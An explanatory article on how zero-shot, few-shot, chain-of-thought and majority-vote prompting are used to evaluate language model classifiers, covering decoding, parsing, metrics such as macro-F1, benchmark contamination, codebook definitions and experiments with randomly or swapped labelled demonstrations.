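# Zero-shot, few-shot, chain-of-thought and majority-vote prompting as ways of evaluating language models

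## How a prompted language model produces a classification score

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Classification means putting an item into one of a fixed set of categories, or labels, such as marking an email as spam or not spam. Researchers often test how well a language model classifies without training it further. They describe the task in the prompt, the text the model receives, and count how often the reply gives the right label. Many do this in several ways and report a score for each. They may include no solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot prompting), include a few (few-shot prompting), or ask for written reasoning before the label (chain-of-thought prompting). They may also ask several times and keep the most frequent label (majority vote).

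In these prompting regimes, or fixed ways of asking, zero-shot scores are usually taken to measure generalisation, few-shot scores adaptation, chain-of-thought scores reasoning, and votes over repeated runs stability. Whether a score supports such an interpretation depends on how it was produced, which is easiest to follow with a single item.

### One item, from text to score

To test whether a model can detect sarcasm in the sentence "Lovely, the train is late again", the tester first fixes a label set, here "sarcastic" and "not sarcastic". The tester also needs a reference label, assigned by a person, to compare with the model's answer. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compares seven prompting methods on five classification datasets. One of these datasets is iSarcasmEval, a test set of 1,400 tweets labelled as sarcastic or not by the people who wrote them. In this example,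 the reference label for the train sentence is "sarcastic".

The tester then writes an instruction with a gap for the item. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting methods, calls this a "prompt template" and uses "prompt" for the text with the item filled in. One template yields 1,400 prompts on iSarcasmEval, so any quirk in the template's wording appears in all of them.

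The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a score for each token that could come next. Its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change under any of the four prompting methods, even when the prompt includes solved examples.

Decoding is the rule that turns these scores into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the front-runner. With scores z and temperature T,

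probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that, at the point where the label begins, the token "sarcastic" has a score of 2, the token "not" has a score of 1, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The model then produces "sarcastic" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the figure approaches 100%, and this limit is called greedy decoding. For this reason, Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023) set the temperature to zero in *AGIEval*, a benchmark built from school, university and professional exams. Guo and colleagues sampled at 0.9, where the model in the example would answer "not sarcastic" in about one run in four, even though "sarcastic" is more probable in every run. Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical replies. *BT-APE* (Zadenoori, Alhoshan and colleagues, 2026), a study that sorts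 software requirements into classes such as functional and non-functional, lists hardware effects and the way servers batch requests as remaining sources of variation.

The reply is still only text. A parser, usually a short pattern-matching program, turns it into one of the allowed labels: "Answer: sarcastic" becomes the label "sarcastic". If the parser recovers no allowed label, the output counts as a parse failure, and a careless parser can change a score with no change in the model. The whole chain for one item is

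predicted label = parser(model(prompt(item, demonstrations)))

where a demonstration is a solved example, an input with its label, placed in the prompt. In zero-shot prompting the set of demonstrations is empty. Decoding sits inside "model", and a fuller notation would list the temperature as well.

An older method needs no parser. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, handled multiple-choice tasks by computing how probable the model found each permitted answer and taking the highest. Longer labels tend to score lower under this method, because the probability of a phrase is a product with one factor per token, and "not sarcastic" has more tokens than "sarcastic". Brown and colleagues corrected for length on most tasks by comparing likelihood per token. They also gave the two options of a binary task meaningful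 names, such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0. The method is still in use. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) picks the answer with the highest likelihood on its benchmarks, with no demonstrations on two of them and ten on the other four.

The two routes can give different answers for the same model and prompt. In direct answering, the model gives its label without reasoning first. Guo and colleagues' formula for this picks the label with the highest probability, which is the likelihood method, but their runs sampled text at temperature 0.9 and parsed it. On an item like the train sentence, the two routes would give different labels in a quarter of runs.

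### From labels to a score

A metric summarizes the predicted labels for the whole test set in one number. Accuracy is the share of items whose predicted label matches the reference label. Every item counts equally, so a common class dominates the score.

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so every class counts equally. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of items the model assigns to the class that belong there, and recall is the share of items belonging to the class that the model assigns to it. Weighted F1, which Zadenoori and colleagues report, weights each class's F1 score by the number of items in the class.

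A set of 100 sentences might include 20 sarcastic ones. One model answers "not sarcastic" every time. Another correctly identifies 15 of the 20 sarcastic sentences but also wrongly labels 20 of the other 80 as sarcastic.

| Model | Accuracy | F1, sarcastic | F1, not sarcastic | Macro-F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not sarcastic" | 80.0 | 0.0 | 88.9 | 44.4 | 71.1 |
| Finds 15 of 20, with 20 false alarms | 75.0 | 54.5 | 82.8 | 68.7 | 77.1 |

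Accuracy prefers the model that has never detected any sarcasm. Macro-F1 puts it 24 points behind.

Accuracy and macro-F1 often differ in published results. With direct answering on iSarcasmEval, Guo and colleagues measured 77.50% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 62.14 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 82.79% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 74.95. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the two metrics differ by less than a point for both models. The choice of metric can also decide which prompting regime looks better. When Qwen3-Max, a large Alibaba model, sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, adding a chain of thought slightly lowered accuracy, from 90.20% to 89.88%, but slightly raised macro-F1, from 88.43 to 89.53.

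### The four regimes written out

For the train sentence, a zero-shot prompt with direct answering could read:

```
Classify the text as "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic".
Reply with one line of the form "Answer: <label>" and nothing else.

Text: Lovely, the train is late again
```

A few-shot prompt keeps the instruction and adds demonstrations:

```
Classify the text as "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic".
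Reply with one line of the form "Answer: <label>" and nothing else.

Text: I just love paying for a gym I never visit
Answer: sarcastic

Text: The bakery on the corner opens at seven
Answer: not sarcastic

Text: What a lovely evening, we stayed until dark
Answer: not sarcastic

Text: Great, another meeting that could have been an email
Answer: sarcastic

Text: Lovely, the train is late again
```

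The four demonstrations show the model what sarcasm is, how to lay out the answer, and where the tester draws the boundary between the two labels. They also suggest that the labels are equally common.

A chain-of-thought prompt drops the demand for a bare label and asks for reasoning:

```
Classify the text as "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic".
Finish with one line of the form "Answer: <label>".

Text: Lovely, the train is late again
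Let's think step by step.
```

A reply might state that late trains annoy people, that "lovely" praises this one, and that "again" suggests a long-running grievance, then end with "Answer: sarcastic". The model now produces the label after a longer text, which includes the reasoning it has just generated. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, the model first draws a reasoning text z given the item x, then a label y given both x and z. An early error in z therefore carries over to y.

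Researchers differ in how they prompt a model for its reasoning and answer. Guo and colleagues prescribe a single format in which the label follows the reasoning. When Zhong and colleagues gave no demonstrations, they called the model twice. They first asked for an explanation, then gave the model the question and that explanation and asked for the answer. When they included demonstrations in the prompt, they got the explanation and answer in one call.

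The majority vote has no prompt of its own. The tester sends one of the three prompts above several times, say five, and parses each reply separately. Each complete answer to one item under one prompt is a run. If the five runs give sarcastic, sarcastic, not sarcastic, sarcastic, not sarcastic, the recorded label is "sarcastic", by three to two:

voted label = the label y that maximises the number of runs k with y_k = y

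An odd number of runs prevents ties between two labels, provided every reply parses. With three or more labels, the winner may have less than half the votes, so the rule is strictly a plurality. Voting also requires the runs to differ, so testers usually sample at a temperature above zero. Zadenoori and colleagues instead set the temperature to zero and voted over three runs to absorb any remaining variation. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) votes over slightly different wordings of the prompt.

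### Three choices, not four steps

Each prompting regime specifies only some of three separate choices, so the regimes do not form a sequence in which each builds on the one before. Papers often list them in a fixed order, as if they did. Zadenoori and colleagues, for example, describe their four prompting baselines (zero-shot, few-shot, chain-of-thought, and chain-of-thought with few-shot) as being "of increasing sophistication".

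| Regime | Demonstrations in the prompt | Reasoning before the label | Runs per recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | none | usually none | usually one |
| Few-shot | a few | usually none | usually one |
| Chain-of-thought | none or a few | yes | usually one |
| Majority vote | none or a few | yes or no | two or more |

"Usually" appears often in the table because the methods' common names don't determine what belongs in those cells. A reader who sees a score of 70% reported "with chain of thought" can't tell whether the prompt included any demonstrations. The confusion arose partly because two methods introduced in 2022 share the name. The original was a few-shot method, with worked reasoning in each demonstration. The later version has no demonstrations and only adds "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents both under one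 heading, in a passage added after its first release.

Majority voting can be combined with the other prompting methods. Its best-known form, self-consistency, takes a majority vote over several sampled chains of thought, but voting doesn't require chains of thought. Schulhoff and colleagues therefore classify it as ensembling, separately from the methods that elicit reasoning. Zadenoori and colleagues applied a three-run vote to every strategy they tested, including zero-shot, so that no strategy alone would benefit from it. In TextReasoningBench, by contrast, a vote over chains of thought is one of the methods being compared. The "zero-shot" rows of the two papers therefore report different things, a three-run vote in the first and the average score of single runs in the second.

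A prompting method can use or omit demonstrations, reasoning and majority voting, which gives eight combinations, and few studies test them all. Zhong and colleagues tested the four without voting. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, averaged 56.4% over their exam tasks with neither demonstrations nor reasoning, 58.4% with reasoning alone, 59.2% with five demonstrations alone and 61.3% with both. Each addition raised the average by two to three points, with or without the other. The older Text-Davinci-003 averaged 38.1%, 37.4%, 41.2% and 40.4% in the same order, so demonstrations helped it and reasoning slightly hurt it. Ranking the methods as successive improvements could not show that demonstrations helped both models while reasoning helped only one.

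*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) has prompt templates for zero-shot, chain-of-thought and few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, but none for few-shot prompting with direct answers. Moving from its zero-shot prompt to its few-shot prompt adds both demonstrations and chain-of-thought reasoning, so the design cannot show what demonstrations do on their own.

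The tester does not always control whether the model reasons before answering. A reasoning model is trained to produce reasoning before it answers, whether or not the prompt asks for any. The argument-classification study used chain-of-thought prompts only for its Llama models, because all the others had a built-in reasoning mode. Even before such models existed, Zhong and colleagues warned in 2023 that chat models could generate reasoning steps unprompted in the zero-shot setting. "Zero-shot" therefore describes only the prompt, and the reply may still include a chain of thought.

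### Where "zero-shot" and "few-shot" come from

Brown and colleagues gave the terms zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot their present meaning. In 2020, the standard practice was to fine-tune a model for every new task, adjusting its weights on thousands or more labelled examples. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was large enough to attempt many tasks from the prompt alone, and its developers needed names for how much help the prompt contained. In the few-shot setting, the model receives K demonstrations and its weights do not change. One-shot is the same with K = 1, and in zero-shot the model receives only an instruction in plain language.

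They typically set K between 10 and 100, as many examples as fitted into a prompt of 2,048 tokens. They drew the examples at random from the task's training set. If the task had a separate development set, they tried several values of K on it and ran the best one on the test set. Many later studies have used fewer examples. Zhong and colleagues used five, and Shen, He and colleagues (2026) used four, one for each category, in *Can Multimodal LLMs 'See' Science Instruction?*, a benchmark of classroom videos.

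Brown and colleagues described a "spectrum" of reliance on task-specific data, with fine-tuning at the far end. It covers only one of the three choices. Chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency arrived two years later and have no position on it. Scores also need not rise along the spectrum. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several, though the zero-shot prompt used a different format from the other two. The paper presents the settings "not as competing alternatives, but as different problem settings".

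"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" is more cautious than much later work about what the prompt settings reveal. A footnote says that its names for the settings are meant to be neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from training. The paper also calls zero-shot prompting "unfairly hard" in some cases, since even a person may be unable to guess the expected format without an example.

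### What researchers take each regime to reveal

Later papers have made stronger claims about what prompting tests. Zhong and colleagues write that the zero-shot setting tests a model's "innate ability to reason and solve problems without explicit training". They say few-shot prompting tests the ability to adapt quickly and learn from limited examples, and they added chain-of-thought prompting to probe reasoning further.

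The link between few-shot prompting and adaptation draws on an older idea about how people learn. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the flexible ability to learn a concept from a handful of examples has long counted as an important aspect of human intelligence, and researchers once cited machine-learning systems' failure at it as evidence that people learn by more than pattern recognition. This history makes a model's improvement after four demonstrations seem significant.

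In a 2026 classification study, Shen and colleagues use a zero-shot baseline to test whether models can apply teaching concepts "from pre-training alone", although their prompt also defined the categories. Zadenoori and colleagues, in another classification study from the same year, attribute the zero-shot score to both the model's pretrained knowledge and the wording of the task. They use few-shot prompting to isolate what demonstrations contribute, and chain-of-thought prompting to test whether reasoning helps with requirements that need several steps of interpretation.

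Repeated runs show how much a model's results vary only if the tester reports the spread, not just the winning label. *LiveClin* (2026), a medical benchmark, runs each model three times under identical settings to check stability and reports the spread. Zadenoori and colleagues also speak of stability, but they combine their three runs by vote, so the final label doesn't show the variation between runs.

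The readings also need different kinds of evidence. A claim about a model's "innate ability" rests on a single score. Zadenoori and colleagues define the contribution of demonstrations as a difference between two scores, which measures that contribution only if the two prompts differ in nothing except the demonstrations.

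## Zero-shot prompting and the claim that it measures generalisation

It is natural to take a correct answer to a zero-shot prompt as evidence that the model can handle a task it never learned. The argument has three premises:

1. The model did not train on this task.
2. The instruction conveys what the labels mean.
3. A wrong answer shows that the model cannot do the task, and not merely that it misunderstood the request.

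If all three are true, the score measures generalisation to a new task. The score is too high if the model trained on the task, and too low if the instruction leaves the labels unclear or the model misreads it. Both errors can affect the same score, and a reader can't tell from the score alone how large each one is.

### Leaked items and familiar tasks

Training can spoil a zero-shot test in two ways. The training data may contain the test items with their labels, so that the model can answer from memory. Or it may contain other examples of the same kind of task, such as thousands of sentences labelled for sarcasm. The model then has to classify new sentences, but it has already seen examples of the task. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, named this second problem task contamination. By their definition, an evaluation is zero-shot only if the model has seen no examples of the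 task.

They looked for contamination by comparing dates across 192 pairs of models and datasets, drawn from 12 models released between 2020 and 2023 and 16 classification datasets. The dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 pairs and newer in 56. Models beat the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label, significantly more often on the older datasets. Conventionally fine-tuned models did about as well on the newer datasets as on the older ones, which suggests that the newer ones weren't simply harder.

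Li and Flanigan also asked the models to produce training examples for each task. GPT-3.5 Turbo could do so for all nine datasets released before 2021, including SST-2, the film-review set that Guo and colleagues still used in 2026. In 51 pairs of model and dataset, the dataset was newer than the model's training data and the model produced no examples. The model significantly beat the majority baseline in only one of these pairs.

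That last figure probably exaggerates the problem. The clean pairs come disproportionately from the models with the oldest training data, and the open models in the study scored near the majority baseline even on datasets they could have trained on. Some models also could not follow the request to produce examples, so their failure to do so is weak evidence that they had not seen the data. A comparison within the GPT-3 series is more convincing. From davinci-001 to davinci-002, performance rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones, whereas a general improvement should have raised both.

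Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, replaced the comparison of dates with an experiment. They use "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training, such as adding question-and-answer data, and they do not regard it as cheating. They tested 56 base models (models without later fine-tuning) on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted

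accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + error

where C is the computation spent on training, c is the point at which models begin to do better than chance, r is the accuracy of guessing, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each kind of task, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions and 600,000 mathematics problems. The advantage shrank to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero.

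Leaked items could have given the newer models their lead, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked the same questions in two formats. The questions came from ARC, a test of school science, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. One format was the usual one for these tests, scored by the likelihood method, and the other was multiple choice with all the options listed.

| Gap between newer and older models, in points | ARC | HellaSwag |
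|---|---|---|
| Likelihood method | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Multiple choice | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Multiple choice, after equal training | 1.4 | 0.9 |

A model that had memorised the answers should have had an advantage in both formats. The newer models led only in multiple choice, which suggests that they had become better at answering questions in that format. On MMLU, the lead also disappeared under the likelihood method.

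These tests put between 5 and 25 demonstrations in the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about zero-shot scores. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) used zero-shot prompts to rank 61 open models on 24 benchmarks, several of them classification sets such as SST-2. They ranked the models first as released and then after fine-tuning each one on the benchmark's own training data. They measured agreement between two benchmarks using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks ordered a pair of models the same way 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% after it. Much of the disagreement between zero-shot rankings therefore seems to come from how well each model's training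 happened to prepare it for each benchmark. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in today's leading models is unknown.

Wang and Heckel (2026) found in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that equal training does not erase all real differences between models. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning led their base model by 27 points on average. When Wang and Heckel gave every model the same brief training, that gap almost vanished, but one version, trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead.

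Developers can also bring training data closer to a test without copying any of the test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores 10 million sampled documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a classifier on those scores, uses it to rank the entire pool of training text, and keeps the top-ranked documents. Even the best-ranked documents are only moderately similar to their nearest benchmark example, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 out of a maximum of 1. A search for copied test items would find little in such data, although the benchmarks guided its selection.

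Developers usually report such searches. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compares all its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, looking for exact copies, near-duplicates and close paraphrases. This is a reasonable defence against leaks, but a model can pass this check even if it was trained thousands of times on the same kind of problem.

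A tester can therefore rarely establish the first premise for a current model and a well-known kind of task. If the items themselves have not leaked, a good score still supports the weaker claim that the model can label new items. But any ordinary classifier trained on labelled examples can generalise in that way, so the score is not evidence that the model can take on new tasks.

### Labels that are narrower than their names

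The second premise fails when a dataset gives an everyday word a technical meaning. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tests models on political event coding, which turns news reports into records of who did what to whom. The labels come from PLOVER, a classification scheme whose codebook defines each label and gives rules for difficult cases. The paper illustrates one rule with a hunger strike by an Algerian activist against abuses by the security forces. Someone who has only the label names might answer as follows.

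| Report | Likely answer from the names alone | PLOVER label |
|---|---|---|
| The activist announces a hunger strike | PROTEST | THREATEN |
| The activist stages a hunger strike | PROTEST | PROTEST |
| The activist ends the strike after negotiations | PROTEST | YIELD |

This reader understands all three reports but labels only one correctly. Under PLOVER, the label depends on whether the action is promised, carried out or halted, and nobody could infer that from the word "protest". At the scheme's coarsest level, which has only two labels, the end of the strike counts as cooperation. A model that gave the same answers would also score one out of three, but not because it had misread the reports.

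He and colleagues measured how much the missing rules lowered scores by having four small open models classify 1,033 examples using 15 labels. With the label names alone, the average macro-F1 was 45.7. Short definitions raised it to 57.4, and fuller guidance, which included examples and rules for commonly confused labels, raised it to 63.3. With only two labels, conflict and cooperation, which already mean roughly what the codebook intends, the full guidance raised the score only from 89.3 to 91.4.

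In *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) got a more mixed result. They asked seven models to name the fallacy in texts from seven datasets, with and without definitions of the fallacies in the prompt. Definitions raised macro-F1 in 27 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset and lowered it in 22, often by less than a point. GPT-4 gained 3.7 points on news about COVID-19 and lost 1.4 on propaganda. Mistral 7B did worse with definitions on six of the seven datasets.

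The model alone does not explain the difference between the two studies, since He and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and it did best with the full guidance. More likely, the difference arises because "ad hominem" and "slippery slope" are textbook terms whose definitions appear all over the web, whereas PLOVER's rule about announced protests does not. Even textbook terms can mislead, however, since datasets may use the same name for a fallacy but define it slightly differently, as Pan and colleagues note. They also found that GPT-4 tended to label many fallacies "hasty generalization". GPT-4 defined this term as a conclusion drawn from insufficient or biased evidence, which also fits several other fallacies.

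When the prompt contains only label names, the model has to rely on their general meanings. *Codebook LLMs* (2024), a study of language models as measuring tools in political science, separates the "general background concept" from the specific construct a researcher has defined, and warns that a model given only brief labels may measure the background concept. *Modelling and Classifying the Components of a Literature Review* (Bolaños, Salatino and colleagues, 2025) defines labels for sentences in research papers, and these definitions can differ considerably from the labels' ordinary meanings. Its "Limitation" label covers only factors in an earlier study's methodology that could affect the study's validity or reliability. A complaint that an earlier system costs too much to run is a limitation in ordinary English but does not fit that definition. Another label, "Overall", conveys almost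 nothing without its definition.

Even a complete codebook may not be enough for a model to reproduce the original coders' labels. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, discuss a codebook for sorting politicians' statements about European summits into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and plain description. After several rounds of training, during which they refined the codebook, the original coders reached an agreement of 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Independent coders who worked from the published document reached only about 0.43. Some of the rules seem to have been agreed in the original team's discussions but not written down. A model with a zero-shot prompt is in the same position as the independent coders, but testers mark it against the original team's labels.

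A model also may not apply a rule just because it is in the prompt. When He and colleagues reversed the order of entries in their fullest codebook, 21.2% of predictions on a subset of 312 examples changed, although every label kept its definition. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling cannot explain the changes.

### When a definition becomes a demonstration

A prompt is usually called zero-shot if it contains no solved examples, even if it includes ten pages of definitions. The term therefore covers very different tests. In the PLOVER experiment, the scores with label names and with full guidance differed by 17.6 points, yet both count as zero-shot.

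Long codebooks also tend to contain examples. The full PLOVER guidance lists "promised aid" under the label AGREE and "sent humanitarian supplies" under AID. Each is effectively a short demonstration, because it pairs an input with its label. A workable rule is to call a prompt zero-shot if it only describes the labels in general terms, and few-shot if it pairs particular texts with labels. Under that rule, the short PLOVER definitions are zero-shot and the full guidance is few-shot.

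Labelled data can influence a prompt without appearing in it. Tai and Li ran a zero-shot model on 573 labelled reports of political violence, studied its mistakes, and rewrote the codebook entries that had caused them. The new wording therefore reflects those reports, even if the prompt contains none of them. They tested the revised codebook on 1,045 other reports, so the evaluation was sound, but a reader would be wrong to take "zero-shot" to mean that nobody needed labelled examples. A paper can avoid this confusion by stating whether the prompt contained label names, definitions or examples, and whether anyone used labelled items to write it.

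Detailed definitions in one respect make the test more informative about generalisation, even if they also make it easier. A model that succeeds with label names alone has relied on meanings it learned in training. Correctly applying an unusual written rule is closer to learning a new task from its description, which is what the generalisation claim was about.

### What a model does and what it could do

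The third premise is that a wrong answer proves inability. To check this for individual errors, Tai and Li propose that a reviewer read five to ten documents from each common type of error alongside the codebook. If the written rule clearly supports the reference label, the model made a mistake. If it supports the model's answer, the reference label is suspect. If the rule is ambiguous or contradictory, the codebook is at fault. If only a new rule could settle the case, the researchers have to decide how to define their concept. Only the first outcome counts against the model. In both codebooks that Tai and Li examined, clearer wording reduced the targeted errors on new documents, with the same model and weights.

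A model can also fail because the form of the task is unfamiliar. Wang and Heckel tested small models on diagnosing patients from their history, examination, laboratory results and scans. Gemma-3-1B, a Google model, got 21.9% right, which was worse than guessing. Wang and Heckel then trained each model, first by rewarding it for solving a single labelled case. Next, they had it answer the unlabelled test cases many times and rewarded responses that matched its majority answer. Gemma-3-1B's accuracy rose to 42.3%, and that of MedGemma-3-4B, a medical version of Gemma, rose from 69.4% to 86%.

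It is debatable whether this procedure reveals an ability or teaches one. The models received a correct diagnosis in only one case, so they must already have had nearly all the medical knowledge behind the higher scores. This argument is much weaker for the method of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on hundreds of thousands of solved problems, which is enough to teach new skills. Wang and Heckel also found on a mathematics benchmark that the gains carried over to questions the models had not practised on, so memorisation of the test questions is an unlikely explanation.

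Two quantities are therefore easy to confuse. One is typical performance, what the model does when simply asked. The other is the elicited maximum, the best it can do when someone works hard to bring the ability out. If S(p) is the model's true accuracy with prompt p, and Q is the set of all methods the tester allows, including p, then

S(p) ≤ max of S(q) over all q in Q

A zero-shot score estimates the left-hand side, and the right-hand side may be far higher. Some models that fail zero-shot recover when given a single demonstration. The gap can be large even without demonstrations. Pan and colleagues tried prompts that made the model analyse the text over several rounds before classifying it. With Llama 3 8B, the best of these scored 7.5 points higher on average than the best single-round prompt. That figure is somewhat inflated, because they chose the best prompt by its score on the same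 data. A fair estimate would choose the prompt on one set of items and measure its score on another.

The distinction matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, where a low score would be good news. These tests are meant to measure what a determined user could get from a model. That user can rewrite the prompt, add demonstrations, try hundreds of times and, if the weights are public, train the model further. A low zero-shot score shows only that one way of asking did not work, so it is weak evidence of safety. A high score is much stronger evidence of danger, because the user needs only one method that works.

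A low score is more reassuring after a serious attempt at elicitation, but that attempt can also fail. When Wang and Heckel left out the single labelled case and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B solely to agree with its own majority answer, the model answered "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time and scored 25.0%. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that training could not help the model. Even the best score obtained is therefore only a lower limit on what the model can do.

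### What a zero-shot score supports

A zero-shot score is good evidence of how a model will perform when used in the same way. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing models as they are to assess "deployment-ready performance", and giving them equal training first to assess what they could achieve after adaptation. A researcher who wants to label 50,000 tweets for sarcasm with a particular model and prompt needs the first kind of test. If the test tweets come from the same source and have not leaked into the model's training data, the score estimates how often the labels will match those of the human annotators. Whether the model learned sarcasm detection from training examples doesn't matter for this purpose. Many current models also reason before answering without being asked, and they will do so when labelling the researcher's tweets.

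A claim that a model can handle new tasks needs a test designed to check it. The label rules should differ from everyday usage and be newer than the model's training data, and the prompt should state them in full. The tester should also check that predictions stay the same after a harmless change, such as reordering the entries, and have people label the same items from the same document. For the codebook on European summits, the relevant human standard would be the independent coders' agreement of 0.43, since they also had only the written rules.

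## Few-shot prompting and the claim that it measures adaptation

If a model scores 60% with no demonstrations and 75% with four, the demonstrations helped. Some testers conclude that the model learned something about the task from the examples, and they treat the 15-point gain as a measure of how well it adapts. But a demonstration contains more than the link between one input and its label.

In the few-shot prompt for the train sentence, the pairing of remarks with labels shows where the boundary between labels lies. The demonstrations also show the label set, the answer format, the kind of text to expect and how common each label seems to be. Any of these could raise the score even if the model did not use which label went with which remark. To find out whether the model learned the boundary, a tester has to break the pairing and keep everything else the same.

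### Demonstrations with random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues ran that experiment in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). They tested six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets and 10 multiple-choice ones. Each model answered with no demonstrations, with 16 correctly labelled ones, and with 16 labelled at random from the label set. They used five different draws of demonstrations, but only three draws and six datasets for the two largest models, one of which was GPT-3.

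They also scored each model in two ways. The direct method is the likelihood method described earlier. The channel method reverses it, comparing how probable the item's text is given each label.

Models usually scored clearly higher with correctly labeled demonstrations than with none. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Most of the benefit therefore remained even when the labels carried no information about the inputs. The researchers then altered other parts of the demonstrations on nine of the datasets.

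| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random labels instead of correct ones | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Random labels, and unrelated sentences instead of task inputs | a further 3 to 16 points lower in three of four set-ups |
| Random English words instead of labels from the label set | a further 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | close to having no demonstrations, or worse |

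The models thus depended more on the label set, the kind of text and the layout than on which label was paired with which input. Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt if learning means picking up the correspondence between inputs and labels, but did if it includes adjusting to the format and to the kinds of input and label shown. "Adaptation" is a fair word for this adjustment, but readers of a few-shot score usually think of adaptation as learning the correspondence.

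Anyone with unlabelled texts can get most of the few-shot gain by attaching random labels to them. The gain over zero-shot prompting therefore overstates what the correct labels taught the model, and the gain over randomly labelled demonstrations is a closer measure.

### When correct labels matter

The small average loss hid large differences between datasets. Min and colleagues themselves found a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on a set of financial news sentences. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, looked at 17 classification datasets one by one. They used the direct method and measured accuracy instead of macro-F1. For each dataset they varied the percentage s of demonstrations with correct labels and fitted a line:

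accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · s

The slope β₁ is the number of points of accuracy the model loses for each percentage point of labels that become wrong. In their set-up it averaged as much as 0.309, which means accuracy fell by about 31 points when all the labels were wrong instead of correct. It ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate speech dataset.

Yoo and colleagues also noticed that the slope was low mainly on datasets where the model did little better than guessing even with correct labels. Wrong labels can't lower such a model's accuracy much. This weakens the original result, because several of the models that Min and colleagues tested with the direct method were no better than guessing on many datasets.

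To compare tasks, Yoo and colleagues proposed the ground-truth label effect ratio, the share of the few-shot gain that disappears when the labels become random:

ratio = (correct − random) / (correct − none)

Each term is the score with that kind of demonstration, and the researchers limit the ratio to between 0 and 1. For a model that scores 60 with no demonstrations, 82 with correct ones and 80 with random ones, the ratio is 2/22, or 0.09.

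Random labels have another drawback as a test of learning, because they contain no rule and even a model that can learn from demonstrations would have nothing to learn from them. If it then relied on what it already knew about the task, its score would barely fall. Consistently wrong labels avoid this problem. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped the two labels in every demonstration, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive", but used the correct labels for scoring. A model that ignores the swapped labels keeps its usual score, while one that follows them falls below 50%.

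OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% accuracy with correct demonstrations and 22.5% when all the labels were swapped, so it was mostly following the new rule. Small models hardly changed their answers. The largest original GPT-3 model fell only to about the level of guessing, which suggests that the swapped examples cancelled the effect of its prior knowledge without teaching it the new rule. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that swapped labels usually reduced accuracy significantly, at least where a model beat guessing to begin with.

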